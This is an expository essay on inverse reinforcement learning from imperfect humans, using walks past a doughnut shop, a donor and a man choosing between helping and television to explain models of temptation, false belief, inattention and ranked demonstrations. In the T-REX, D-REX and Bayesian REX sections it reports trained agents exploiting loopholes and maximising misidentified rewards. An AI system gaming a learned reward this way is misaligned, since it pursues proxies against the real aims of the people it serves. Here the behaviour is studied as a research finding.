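The paper's main test case is a walk to lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. The route passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close she goes inside. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and she reaches the cafe.

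To see why, suppose a doughnut is worth 10, lunch at the cafe is worth 21, and k = 1. A second branch of the doughnut shop is nearer the start but on a different route.

| Option | Value from the start | Value outside the doughnut shop on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop, 5 steps away | 10/6 = 1.67 | |
| Doughnut shop on the route, 6 steps | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10 |
| Cafe by the short route, 9 steps | 21/10 = 2.10 | 21/4 = 5.25 |
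| Cafe by the long route, 11 steps | 21/12 = 1.75 | |

Alice sees that the short route to the cafe has the highest value and takes it. Outside the doughnut shop on that route, she values a doughnut now at 10 and walking three more steps to the cafe at 5.25, so she has the doughnut. Beth knows that she would do the same, so for her the short route leads to a doughnut worth 1.43. The long route to the cafe is worth 1.75 and the nearer doughnut shop 1.67, so she takes the long route.

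Alice's walk can't be explained by a simple wish for a doughnut, because she passed up the nearer shop, or by a simple wish to eat at the cafe. A learner that allows only for noise has to assume a lot of it. A learner that allows for naive agents can infer that she values the cafe more than doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop on the way. With the numbers above, the cafe must be worth between 16.7 and 40 to her. Beth's walk puts its value to her between 20 and 40, because below 20 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 40 she could have trusted herself on the short route.

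Such a narrow range counts against the temptation explanation, so one odd walk is weak evidence of temptation. If the learner's prior for the cafe is uniform from 0 to 100, only a fifth of it is compatible with Beth's detour. When Evans and colleagues gave their model a single walk and no information about the person's tastes or knowledge, simple preferences or false beliefs came out as more probable explanations than temptation. Alice might like the second shop better, or not know that the nearer one was open.

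### Twice out of three times

Given three walks by the same person, the model of Evans and colleagues can favour the option she chose less often. She eats at a doughnut shop on two of the walks and makes Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts, but theirs gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that she prefers the cafe.

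A simplified calculation shows how her less frequent choice can come out as her more likely preference. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between two accounts of her: she prefers the cafe but gives in when doughnuts are close, or she prefers doughnuts and sometimes wanders. If the two doughnut lunches are equally likely on both accounts, they cancel out of Bayes' theorem, and only the detour affects the result. The probability that she prefers the cafe is then 0.59 if the detour is just 1.44 times as likely on the first account as on the second.

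The result therefore depends on how likely accidental detours are in the learner's model. The probability that she prefers the cafe would rise from 0.59 to 0.74 if a doughnut lover were half as likely to make the detour by accident. Evans and colleagues report the same effect in the full model, where the figure rises above 0.59 as they lower the prior probability of high noise.

The answer also depends on how common the learner thinks this kind of temptation is. In the simplified calculation, a learner that expected one person in ten to be like this, and the rest to be wandering doughnut lovers, would end at 0.14. The paper's uniform priors were a neutral starting point for a demonstration and weren't measured in a population. A learner that used the model on real people would need a source for these priors, which largely determine the answer when there are only three observations.

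A record of ten similar evenings would not help the learner much with the smoker, because the cigarette is equally close on all of them. The learner needs to see him choose at different distances from it. If he leaves his wallet behind when he goes for a walk, he is doing what Beth did.

### Later models of short-sighted people

Few researchers have followed Evans and colleagues in this. Skalse and Abate observe that most work on IRL still assumes exponential discounting. They also prove that even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour may not pin down his reward function well enough to determine what a consistent planner with his values would do. In 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* still described IRL as assuming that people are approximately optimal. In economics, the 2025 paper on present-biased discount functions estimates β and δ from people's choices,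 but its method assumes that they foresee their own bias and does not readily extend to people like Alice.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model a related failing using much richer data. They recorded 52 people steering a pedestrian across simulated traffic, and reused recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their learner fits one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A router estimates from the current situation how far ahead the person is probably looking. The model can therefore represent someone who is far-sighted on an empty road and short-sighted in front of a lorry, which a model with a single k cannot.

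On episodes held out from training, the learner predicted the person's actual action 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the time in the highway task, compared with 62.9%. Measures of the foresight it inferred also correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, so the router probably captured something real about them.

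These results support modelling the planner, but they give weaker support to the idea that doing so reveals different values. Kim and colleagues found that their reward function was consistent with the one learned by the standard method. Most of the improvement came from a better account of how people pursue the same reward. Looking a few seconds ahead in traffic is also quite different from weakness of will, since a driver who misjudges a gap has usually not resolved to act differently.

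### Which preferences are the real ones

The 0.59 is the probability that the walker's *undiscounted* utility is higher for the cafe. To say that she really prefers the cafe, we have to assume that she values undiscounted utility and that discounting is a fault in how she pursues it. Her walks cannot confirm this, because they are equally compatible with her values changing as she approaches the shop, so that she does value the doughnut when she eats it.

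There are good reasons to make the assumption. When rewards are far enough off, a hyperbolic discounter gives almost equal weight to those that come close together in time, so his preferences approach the undiscounted ones. These preferences stay the same over long periods, whereas the craving comes and goes. People also inconvenience themselves to act on them, as Beth does when she takes the long way round, and nobody pays for a contract that forces them to eat doughnuts. Holton adds that temptation can corrupt judgment, so that a tempted person sincerely thinks best what he would have rejected when calmer. In the smoker's case, the assumption agrees with what he says he values.

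The objection is that this approach favours the planning self by definition. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences are inconsistent over time, there is no longer an unambiguous way to rank one policy above another. The man thinks he should exercise when he is at the counter, but thinks he should go home when he reaches the gym door. The learner adds −1, −16 and 30, gets 13, and concludes that he should exercise, which is the view he held at the counter.

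The learner's conclusion can even contradict the man's choice at the counter. If the benefits of exercise were worth 24, buying a membership and exercising would be worth −1 − 8 + 8 = −1 to him at the counter, so he would not buy one. The plan would seem worthwhile only if he considered it at least one step earlier; at one step earlier, its value would be about 0.17. The undiscounted total is 7, from which the learner would infer that he really wants to exercise.

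Using β and δ makes the assumption more modest, because the learner can correct for β as a weakness and leave δ alone as a taste. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than a slightly longer one in thirty years isn't necessarily weak-willed. But the modeller still decides which parameter counts as a weakness and which as a taste.

Sometimes it is also better to abandon a plan than to keep it. Holton mentions a person who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and who would be foolish to persist once the thirst became severe. Nomy Arpaly's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Emily, who has always thought it best to pursue a doctorate in chemistry. She has grown restless and sad, and her talents do not suit the work, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. If she quits on impulse, she acts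 against her own judgment but does what she has most reason to do. A learner that attributed her quitting to temptation would try to get her to resume the doctorate.

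## The view that the gap is ignorance, inattention or inexperience

A woman who sets out for one restaurant and eats at another may have given in to temptation on the way, or she may have found the first one closed. Much of what looks like weakness or hypocrisy could have a similarly innocent explanation. People can hold the values they profess and still fail to live by them because they didn't know something, didn't notice it or hadn't learned what to do. To infer their values, a learner has to model what they knew as well as what they wanted.

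### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues put beliefs into the same model that they use for temptation. The demonstrator is unsure which state s she is in, so she has a belief p(s), which gives each possible state a probability. When she observes something, o, she updates her belief by Bayes' theorem:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

She still chooses by the noisily rational rule, but her expected utility is now an average over the states she thinks possible. Without discounting, it is

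EU(a) = Σₛ p(s | o) · [U(s, a) + expected future utility]

The learner cannot see her belief, so it infers it together with her utilities, as it does with k and α.

Their example reuses Beth's long walk to the vegetarian cafe, on a route that also passes a closed noodle shop. Beth may have gone that way to avoid the doughnut shop, or she may have wanted noodles, found the noodle shop shut and carried on to the cafe. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the walk is evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence either way, because she would have taken the same route whether or not she liked them.

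Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk and, like the model, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation.

### A donor whose charity saves nobody

Suppose a donor says she wants lives saved, but gives to a charity that saves none. With each gift she forgoes 2 units of utility from other uses of the money. She responds to eight appeals out of ten, so with α = 1, giving must be worth 1.39 units more to her than not giving, and she must expect 3.39 units of utility from each gift. A learner that assumes she knows the charity saves no lives cannot attribute this utility to lives saved. It will conclude that she enjoys giving for its own sake, and an assistant that acted on this conclusion might set up regular payments to the charity.

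A learner that allows for false beliefs could consider two kinds of donor. One values a gift that saves lives at 3.39, so she gives 80% of the time if she believes that the charity works and 12% of the time if she believes that it doesn't. The other puts no value on saving lives, and gives 12% of the time whatever she believes. Let q be the probability that the donor believed the charity worked, and assume for now that it is the same for both kinds. If the learner starts with even odds and sees one gift, then

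P(values lives | gave) = [0.8q + 0.12(1 − q)] / [0.8q + 0.12(1 − q) + 0.12]

| Probability that she believed the charity worked | Probability that she values saving lives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the gift is like Beth walking past a noodle shop she knows is closed, and the learner's estimate of the person's values does not change.

Most donors are not certain whether the charity works. If a donor thinks it works with probability p and values a working gift at v, eight gifts out of ten show only that p · v = 3.39. She may be 90% sure it works and value a working gift at 3.77, 50% sure and value it at 6.78, or 10% sure and value it at 33.9. Observing more of her choices cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they all predict that she gives 80% of the time.

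News about the charity can separate them. Suppose she reads a damning evaluation of the kind that 95% of failing charities and 5% of working ones receive. By the update rule, a donor who was 90% sure of the charity is now 32% sure, and gives 31% of the time. A donor who was 50% sure is now 5% sure, and gives 16% of the time. A donor who gives for the pleasure of it still gives 80% of the time. But the learner has to know how much she trusts the evaluation. If she distrusts whoever wrote it, she will keep giving for a reason unrelated to how much she values lives.

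This also assumes that the learner is right about the charity. If the donor has visited its clinics and the learner has only read a bad newspaper article, the learner will wrongly conclude that the donor, who knows more about the charity, has a false belief.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with the trade-off between belief and value by learning the beliefs first. It assumes that a person acts almost optimally according to her own idea of how the world responds to her actions, which may be wrong but doesn't change. The algorithm infers her beliefs from her actions in tasks whose rewards are already known, then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks.

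The method needs several known tasks. If there were only one, any action could be explained by saying the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Requiring the same belief to explain her behaviour in every task rules out most such explanations.

They tested this on a simulated user in a seven-by-seven grid who was mistaken about the controls, so that her "left" button might really move her down. Standard IRL, which assumes the user knows what the buttons do, failed to learn her rewards, but it learned them accurately when given the beliefs the algorithm had inferred. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as one would expect if her behaviour shows only something like p · v.

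Reddy and his co-authors also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed and appeared to underestimate gravity. According to the algorithm, their play would have been closer to optimal if the game ran more slowly. When software replaced each player's input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, they landed successfully much more often. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

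These players may have understood the physics but been too slow to use it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the world works may still plan with a simplified version of it, and a slower game would suit them too. The software inferred what each player was trying to do next, but not the rewards behind it. Only the experiments with simulated users tested whether the method could recover unknown rewards.

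For the donor, a known task might be to name the charity that saves the most lives per pound, with a £50 prize if she is right. She presumably wants the £50, so her answer would show what she believes about charities, however much she values lives.

### Things people fail to notice

A person can know a fact and still not have it in mind when she acts. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as if only some of the objects around her existed. She picks a set of objects C to attend to with probability

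P(C) ∝ exp[V(C) − |C| + H(C)]

V(C) is how well the driver will really do if she plans using only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects, which matters because each takes some effort to keep in mind. H(C) represents habits, such as a Californian's habit of ignoring ice. The learner knows the driver's rewards and infers her habits from how she drives.

In a toy world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, the method recovered the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers fairly well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that it outweighed the drivers' habits, so those habits had less effect on how they drove.

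Banerjee and colleagues also trained an ordinary IRL learner on the behaviour of a driver who tended to overlook ice. The learner assumed that she saw everything, so it could explain her driving over ice only as a liking for ice, noise or impatience. Even its best fit drove more erratically than she did, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that she crossed about equally often. In this case, unlike the smoker's, the wrong explanation also made worse predictions. However, the learner could only add fixed bonuses for driving on ice, and a more flexible reward might have matched her better.

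The method also worked in ten traffic scenes taken from real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver. The demonstrators were all simulated and their rewards were known, so the results show that a learner can infer inattention when it is given the values. With the donor and the smoker, the learner would have to infer both the values and the inattention, which is harder.

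If a learner can't tell whether someone doesn't care about something or cares but neglects it, it can ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May 2026, describes a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table from people who guide it by hand. If they are careful to keep the cup upright, its tilt will vary little between demonstrations. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies a lot, they either didn't care about the laptop or were too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot tells them it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. It then relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

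In simulation, this recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for demonstrations without explanation worsened it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first worsened it by 0.016. But the improvement depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When it treated them all alike, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. When it applied the special weighting to all three groups of demonstrations, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Much of the benefit of asking seems to come from knowing what people were paying attention to when they answered. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it.

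The study told participants at the start that all four features of the task mattered, including the distance from electronics, so no participant was supposed to be indifferent to any of them. It therefore tested a remedy for inattention, but not whether the robot could tell inattention from indifference. In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model had already removed the features that it judged a typical person would not care about.

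### People who are still learning

A new donor may give badly for a while and then improve. She may even be finding out what she likes, as people do when they try unfamiliar kinds of music. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models demonstrators who estimate how good each action is and revise the estimate after every attempt. The algorithm that infers their preferences is given the rule they use to revise their estimates, but not what they find rewarding.

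Such a demonstrator can reveal more than an experienced one. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so his choices reveal nothing about his taste in fruit. Someone who doesn't know it tends to press a button again after getting a fruit he likes and switch after getting one he doesn't. Similarly, what the donor does after a charity disappoints her can be more informative than years of regular gifts.

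Giles and Chan also tested what happens when an observer inferring someone's reward function ignores that the person is still learning. In a simulated grid, the observer chose among 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts by a demonstrator who was still learning, an observer that assumed the demonstrator was experienced gave the true reward function a probability of barely more than 4%. Errors about how the demonstrator learned mattered less. For one demonstrator, the observer gave the true function at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings. These results suggest that recognising that someone is learning matters more than knowing exactly how they learn, although nobody in the experiments was human.

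*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, examines how much an observer could infer from such a person. It first assumes only that her *regret* per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is the reward she would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward she earned. An observer can then discover her best action but not, in general, how she values the others. If she always gives to the same charity, she may care about that charity alone or value them all equally, because her regret is zero in both cases.

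The paper then assumes that she is noisily rational and that her estimates approach the truth quickly enough. Because she occasionally chooses worse actions, the observer can learn how much worse they are, and the observer's average error about the whole reward function shrinks as the record grows. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every action, and it is weak for actions she rarely takes.

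Both versions fit people who get feedback on their choices. A cook finds out the same evening whether the recipe worked, but a donor may never learn whether anyone survived because of her, and a smoker's illness may take decades to appear. Donors and smokers can therefore build up long records of choices without their beliefs becoming any more accurate.

### Ignorance that people choose

If the donor could have checked the charity in an evening and never did, her ignorance may itself show what she values. Suppose the effort of reading is a loss of 1 unit to her, and the reading would lead her to a charity that certainly works. If she would otherwise give to her present charity, the reading is worth (1 − p) · v to her, where 1 − p is the chance that her gift is wasted and v is the value of a gift that isn't wasted.

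For the donor who is 50% sure and values a working gift at 6.78, the reading is worth 3.39. Under the noisily rational rule with α = 1, she would skip it only 8% of the time. For the donor who is 90% sure and values a working gift at 3.77, the reading is worth 0.38, which is too little to make it worthwhile, and she would skip it 65% of the time. Someone who gives for the pleasure of giving gains nothing from the reading and would skip it 73% of the time. Failing to check is therefore strong evidence against caring about lives if the donor had serious doubts about the charity, and almost no evidence if she was confident in it.

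The attention model of Banerjee and colleagues has a similar implication. Drivers in their model notice parked cars because hitting one matters to them, so if a driver keeps overlooking something easy to see, it probably matters less to her.

Choice also affects the probabilities in the table above. The learner should set q to the probability that a donor who values lives would believe in this charity, and such donors are more likely to have checked whether it works. If half of them would have found out that it fails, a gift to it raises the probability that the donor values lives to 0.79 instead of 0.87.

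Some people go further and avoid the facts on purpose, as subjects do in some experiments on generosity. This is odd behaviour for someone who is indifferent, even though it looks worse than failing to check. A donor who cared nothing for saving lives could read the evaluation calmly. If she throws it away unread, she probably expects it to spoil her pleasure in giving or oblige her to do something. That suggests she cares about saving lives, or at least about being someone who does.

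## The view that people can rank better conduct than they can produce

A person can know the facts, keep them in mind and still act badly. But he may recognise better conduct when he sees it, just as someone who sings out of tune can often hear which of two attempts was closer to the right note. If so, a learner should ask people to compare their attempts, then look for a reward function that explains the comparisons.

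Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal. A machine that maximises such a reward does about as well as the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, found that a machine could often do much better than the demonstrator by learning from *ranked demonstrations*, which are recorded attempts ordered from worse to better, none of which needs to be good.

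### Three days of helping and television

Suppose a man has six free hours a day, which he splits between helping a neighbour and watching television. Over three days he helped for one hour, then two, then three, and he thinks each day was better than the one before.

A machine that imitated him would end up near his average, (2, 4). If the noisily rational learner treated each hour as a separate choice, it would count twelve hours of television and six of helping. With α = 1, it would estimate that an hour of television is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more to him than an hour of helping.

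His ranking points the other way. Suppose a day's score is

R = wₕ · (hours of helping) + wₜ · (hours of television)

Each day has one more hour of helping and one less of television than the day before, so its score is higher by wₕ − wₜ. The weights match his ranking only if wₕ is greater than wₜ. The best way to spend six hours is then (6, 0), all helping and no television, which he has never managed.

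The ranking doesn't determine how much each activity is worth. Helping could be worth 1 an hour and television 0, or helping could be worth 0 and television −1. Both fit the ranking because his hours always add up to six. The difference would matter if he could also go for a walk, worth 0 an hour. Helping would be better than walking in the first case and equally good in the second.

If he slept eight hours every night, his ranking also contains no information about sleep. A learner that scored sleep at 0 and helping at 1 would recommend fourteen hours of helping and no sleep.

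Even (6, 0) depends on assuming that each extra hour of helping adds the same amount. If a day's score were −(hours of helping − 4)², the three days would score −9, −4 and −1, which matches the order he gave. Six hours of helping would score −4, the same as his second day. The learner could test this assumption by asking him to compare (4, 2) with (6, 0).

### How T-REX learns from a ranking

Brown and colleagues call their method T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. In place of the two weights, it has a neural network that gives each state a score. The total for an attempt τ, written R̂(τ), is the sum of the scores of the states along the way. Training pushes the network to give higher totals to higher-ranked attempts. For two attempts i and j, the modelled probability that j is better is

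P(j better than i) = exp R̂(τⱼ) / [exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)]

This is the noisily rational rule with α = 1, applied to a choice between two whole attempts. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, the sum of −ln P over all pairs, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct order.

The three days make three pairs. If both activities have the same value, each pair gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. If an hour of helping is worth 1 more than an hour of television, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.75. If television is worth 1 more, the loss is 4.75.

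A reward function that scores everything the same makes any conduct optimal, so ordinary IRL has trouble ruling it out. A single ranked pair, however, counts against it. The loss keeps falling as the advantage of helping grows (it is 0.27 at an advantage of 2), so the ranking shows which activity the man prefers but not by how much.

T-REX models how the man judged his days. It has no planner, meaning no model of how he came to spend them that way, so his clumsiness and weakness affect the result only if they affect his judgement.

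Twelve attempts make only 66 pairs, which is too few to train a network that processes images. T-REX therefore trains on short extracts, and labels an extract from a better attempt as better than one from a worse attempt. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor attempt can include stretches of good play. For most of the video games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of extracts, each 50 to 100 observations long. They got better results when the extract from the better game started no earlier in play than the other, probably because this taught the network to reward progress. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent on each game for 50 million frames, with the learned reward in place of the real score.

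### How well it worked

To get demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues partly trained a program on each game's real score and saved copies of it along the way. They recorded twelve playthroughs by these copies and ranked the playthroughs by real score, but hid the score from the reward network.

In a second test, they asked online workers to compare videos of the same games, two at a time. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

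| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | T-REX with human ranking | Pairs that humans ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
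| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Two standard imitation methods never did. (The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so they are a little optimistic.)

T-REX also did well with simulated bodies learning to run. In HalfCheetah, the best of the weakest set of demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. With a better set, the best demonstration covered 89.9 and T-REX covered 143.4, while a program trained on the real distance covered 199.1. But with a four-legged body called Ant, T-REX covered only 7.3 after a demonstration that covered 54.6.

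Some of the successes were odd. In Pong, the network had learned to prefer long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the network's scores matched the real ones poorly, but the program found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge, which never happened in the demonstrations. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the learner found the right reward function.

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, ranked by real score. T-REX far exceeded the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the best novice's 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, compared with 1,360. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn values this way, since most of what people do involves balancing several aims.

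T-REX trained on human rankings beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It succeeded in Beam Rider with rankings that were only 63% accurate, but failed in Enduro with rankings that were 59% accurate. When Brown and colleagues added random errors to the ranking in one of the running tasks, T-REX still worked with about 15% of the pairs wrong. They regard the workers' accuracy as a lower limit, since some may have clicked at random and none were ranking their own play.

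These workers had read a short description of each game's goal before they judged, so they were measuring success at a goal somebody had given them. But a learner that asks the man about his three days is meant to discover the goal from his answers.

The ranking doesn't always need a judge. In the running tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked attempts by when they occurred, assuming that a program improves as it trains. T-REX did about as well as before in most cases. It could learn from a new cook's first year in the same way, but if a man slowly gave up on his ideals, it would wrongly rank his latest conduct as his best.

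### When a learner can beat its teacher

According to Brown and colleagues, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features of conduct count in favour and which count against. In the case of the man with six free hours, the learner would only need to know that helping counts in favour and television against. The best day is then (6, 0) whatever the exact weights, and the man needn't rank anything. His professed values could supply this information, although the learner would need it for every feature, including sleep.

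Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that doesn't require this knowledge. Let J* be the best achievable total of true reward and J_demo the demonstrator's total. A learner with discount factor γ is certain to do better than the demonstrator if

J* − J_demo > e + 2m/(1 − γ)

Here m is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and e measures how much the learned policy's conduct differs from the best policy's. With γ = 0.9, m = 0.05 and e = 0, the demonstrator must fall short of the best total by more than 1.

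The condition helps explain T-REX's results, because a bad demonstrator leaves more room for improvement. It is less useful in practice, because calculating m requires knowing the true reward function.

The same paper estimates that each comparison between two randomly chosen attempts eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons eliminate about 99% of them. But the man's three comparisons all impose the same condition, that wₕ is greater than wₜ, so the second and third eliminate nothing. To eliminate more, he would have to compare days that differ in other ways, such as how much he slept.

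### A ranking made from noise

People may not have the time or patience to rank their conduct, so Brown, Goo and Niekum devised D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates a ranking automatically. It first trains a program to copy the demonstrator. It then runs the copy at several values of ε, the probability that the copy acts at random. It ranks attempts with lower ε above those with higher ε and passes the ranking to T-REX.

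Adding noise should make behaviour worse if the demonstrator is better than random. Anything that becomes rarer as the noise increases is then probably something the demonstrator wants, while anything that stays equally common probably doesn't matter to them.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. Its margins in the two running tasks were 77% and 418%. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. In some games, the program had learned to sit at the start screen and collect a small reward for staying alive, so the researchers added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

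These demonstrators were unskilled, and their mistakes were presumably fairly haphazard. A systematic weakness is different, as the man with six free hours illustrates. He spends a third of them helping, so an accurate copy would do the same. A program that chose at random between helping and television would spend half of them helping. With noise ε, the copy's expected hours of helping are therefore

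6 · [(1 − ε)/3 + ε/2] = 2 + ε

Noisier days contain more helping, so D-REX, which ranks the least noisy days highest, infers that television is better and recommends (0, 6). T-REX, using the man's own ranking, recommended (6, 0).

D-REX requires the demonstrator to be better than random. By his own account, the smoker is worse than random at choosing whether to smoke, since he smokes on eight evenings out of ten and a coin toss would have him smoke on five. But he is much better than random at almost everything else, such as crossing roads and going to work. A D-REX learner that watched his whole day would find that adding noise to his behaviour ruined it, and would learn to value smoking along with careful driving. As it moved further from noise, it would learn to smoke more consistently than he does.

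The proof that noise degrades conduct assumes that the copy has the same chance of taking the best action in every situation. It therefore excludes this case, because weakness of will tends to make that chance low in a few situations and high in the rest.

### How much a good ranking is worth

Like Ramachandran and Amir's method, Bayesian REX produces a probability distribution over reward functions, but it uses rankings as evidence. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared it with ordinary Bayesian IRL on 100 random grids of 36 squares. Four features scattered over the squares determined the reward. They measured loss as how much less reward the resulting policy earned than the best possible policy.

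| Method and evidence | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 or less |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

With 30 ranked demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 and Bayesian IRL had a loss of 3.158. The gap is large partly because the comparison was unequal. The demonstrations were random walks ranked by the true reward, but the Bayesian IRL learner didn't use the ranking and assumed the walker was nearly perfect. A version of Bayesian IRL that could treat some demonstrations as good and others as bad had a loss of 0.843 at best, with 20 demonstrations.

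The comparison between ranked random walks and optimal demonstrations is more informative. With only two demonstrations, learning from ranked walks worked much worse, because two walks make only one pair to rank. With ten or more, it worked about as well, so a teacher who acted at random but judged perfectly was about as useful as one who acted perfectly. This strongly supports the view, provided that somebody can judge perfectly, but in these grids the rankings came from the true reward function.

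### Rewards that latch onto the wrong feature

A learner can predict a person's rankings correctly and still be wrong about the reason for them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related mistake in CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. If the man's neighbour thanked him more warmly on the days he helped more, a learner might conclude that he wants thanks, and an assistant relying on that conclusion might steer him towards people who are easily impressed.

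Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, and found that irrelevant features, errors in people's stated preferences and gaps in what the learner can observe all make the mistakes worse. A machine that maximises a mistaken reward moves into situations unlike those it learned from, where the mistaken reward is high but the true reward is low. This is a particular danger for a method that aims to go beyond its demonstrations, because it is designed to seek days that the man never had, such as (6, 0).

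Bayesian REX gives partial warning when a learned reward is misleading. In Beam Rider, longer games had usually been better ones, and the average learned reward gave a player that did nothing for nearly 100,000 steps a predicted score of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four real players. But the inactive player's score varied widely across the plausible reward functions, and the lowest 5% of its scores were −1,557 or below.

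A good policy can also cause disagreement. In Breakout, a policy that played very well looked risky because it reached bricks that no demonstrator had hit. Brown and colleagues added one game by this policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one game by a player that did nothing, ranked below them. The estimates were then right for both. Similarly, a learner could describe (6, 0) to the man and ask where it belongs in his ranking before helping him live that way.

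The researchers also recorded a human player who only pretended to play Beam Rider, moving about and firing while trying not to hit anything. Bayesian REX predicted 8.4 for this player, 10.7 for a poor player who was trying and 12.4 for a good one. So it could distinguish pretending from playing badly, at least in these few recordings and when it had learned what success looks like from an accurate ranking.

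### Several people who each get something right

A ranking may not exist if people are good at different things. One person may be honest but mean with money, while another is generous but tells lies. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (May 2026) drop the ranking and instead require a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible conduct. The learner rejects every reward function under which any demonstrator falls short by more than their limit. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of remaining reward functions but never enlarge it.

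In one test, each demonstrator crossed a grid of 400 squares knowing only one of its 20 shortcuts. The learner's error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that assumes random errors, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

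Kim and colleagues also prove that for some sets of demonstrators, a T-REX-style method keeps a fixed error, while their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer. Their guarantees assume that the limits are correct, so someone must know roughly how badly each person behaves. When nobody does, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them by trial and error.

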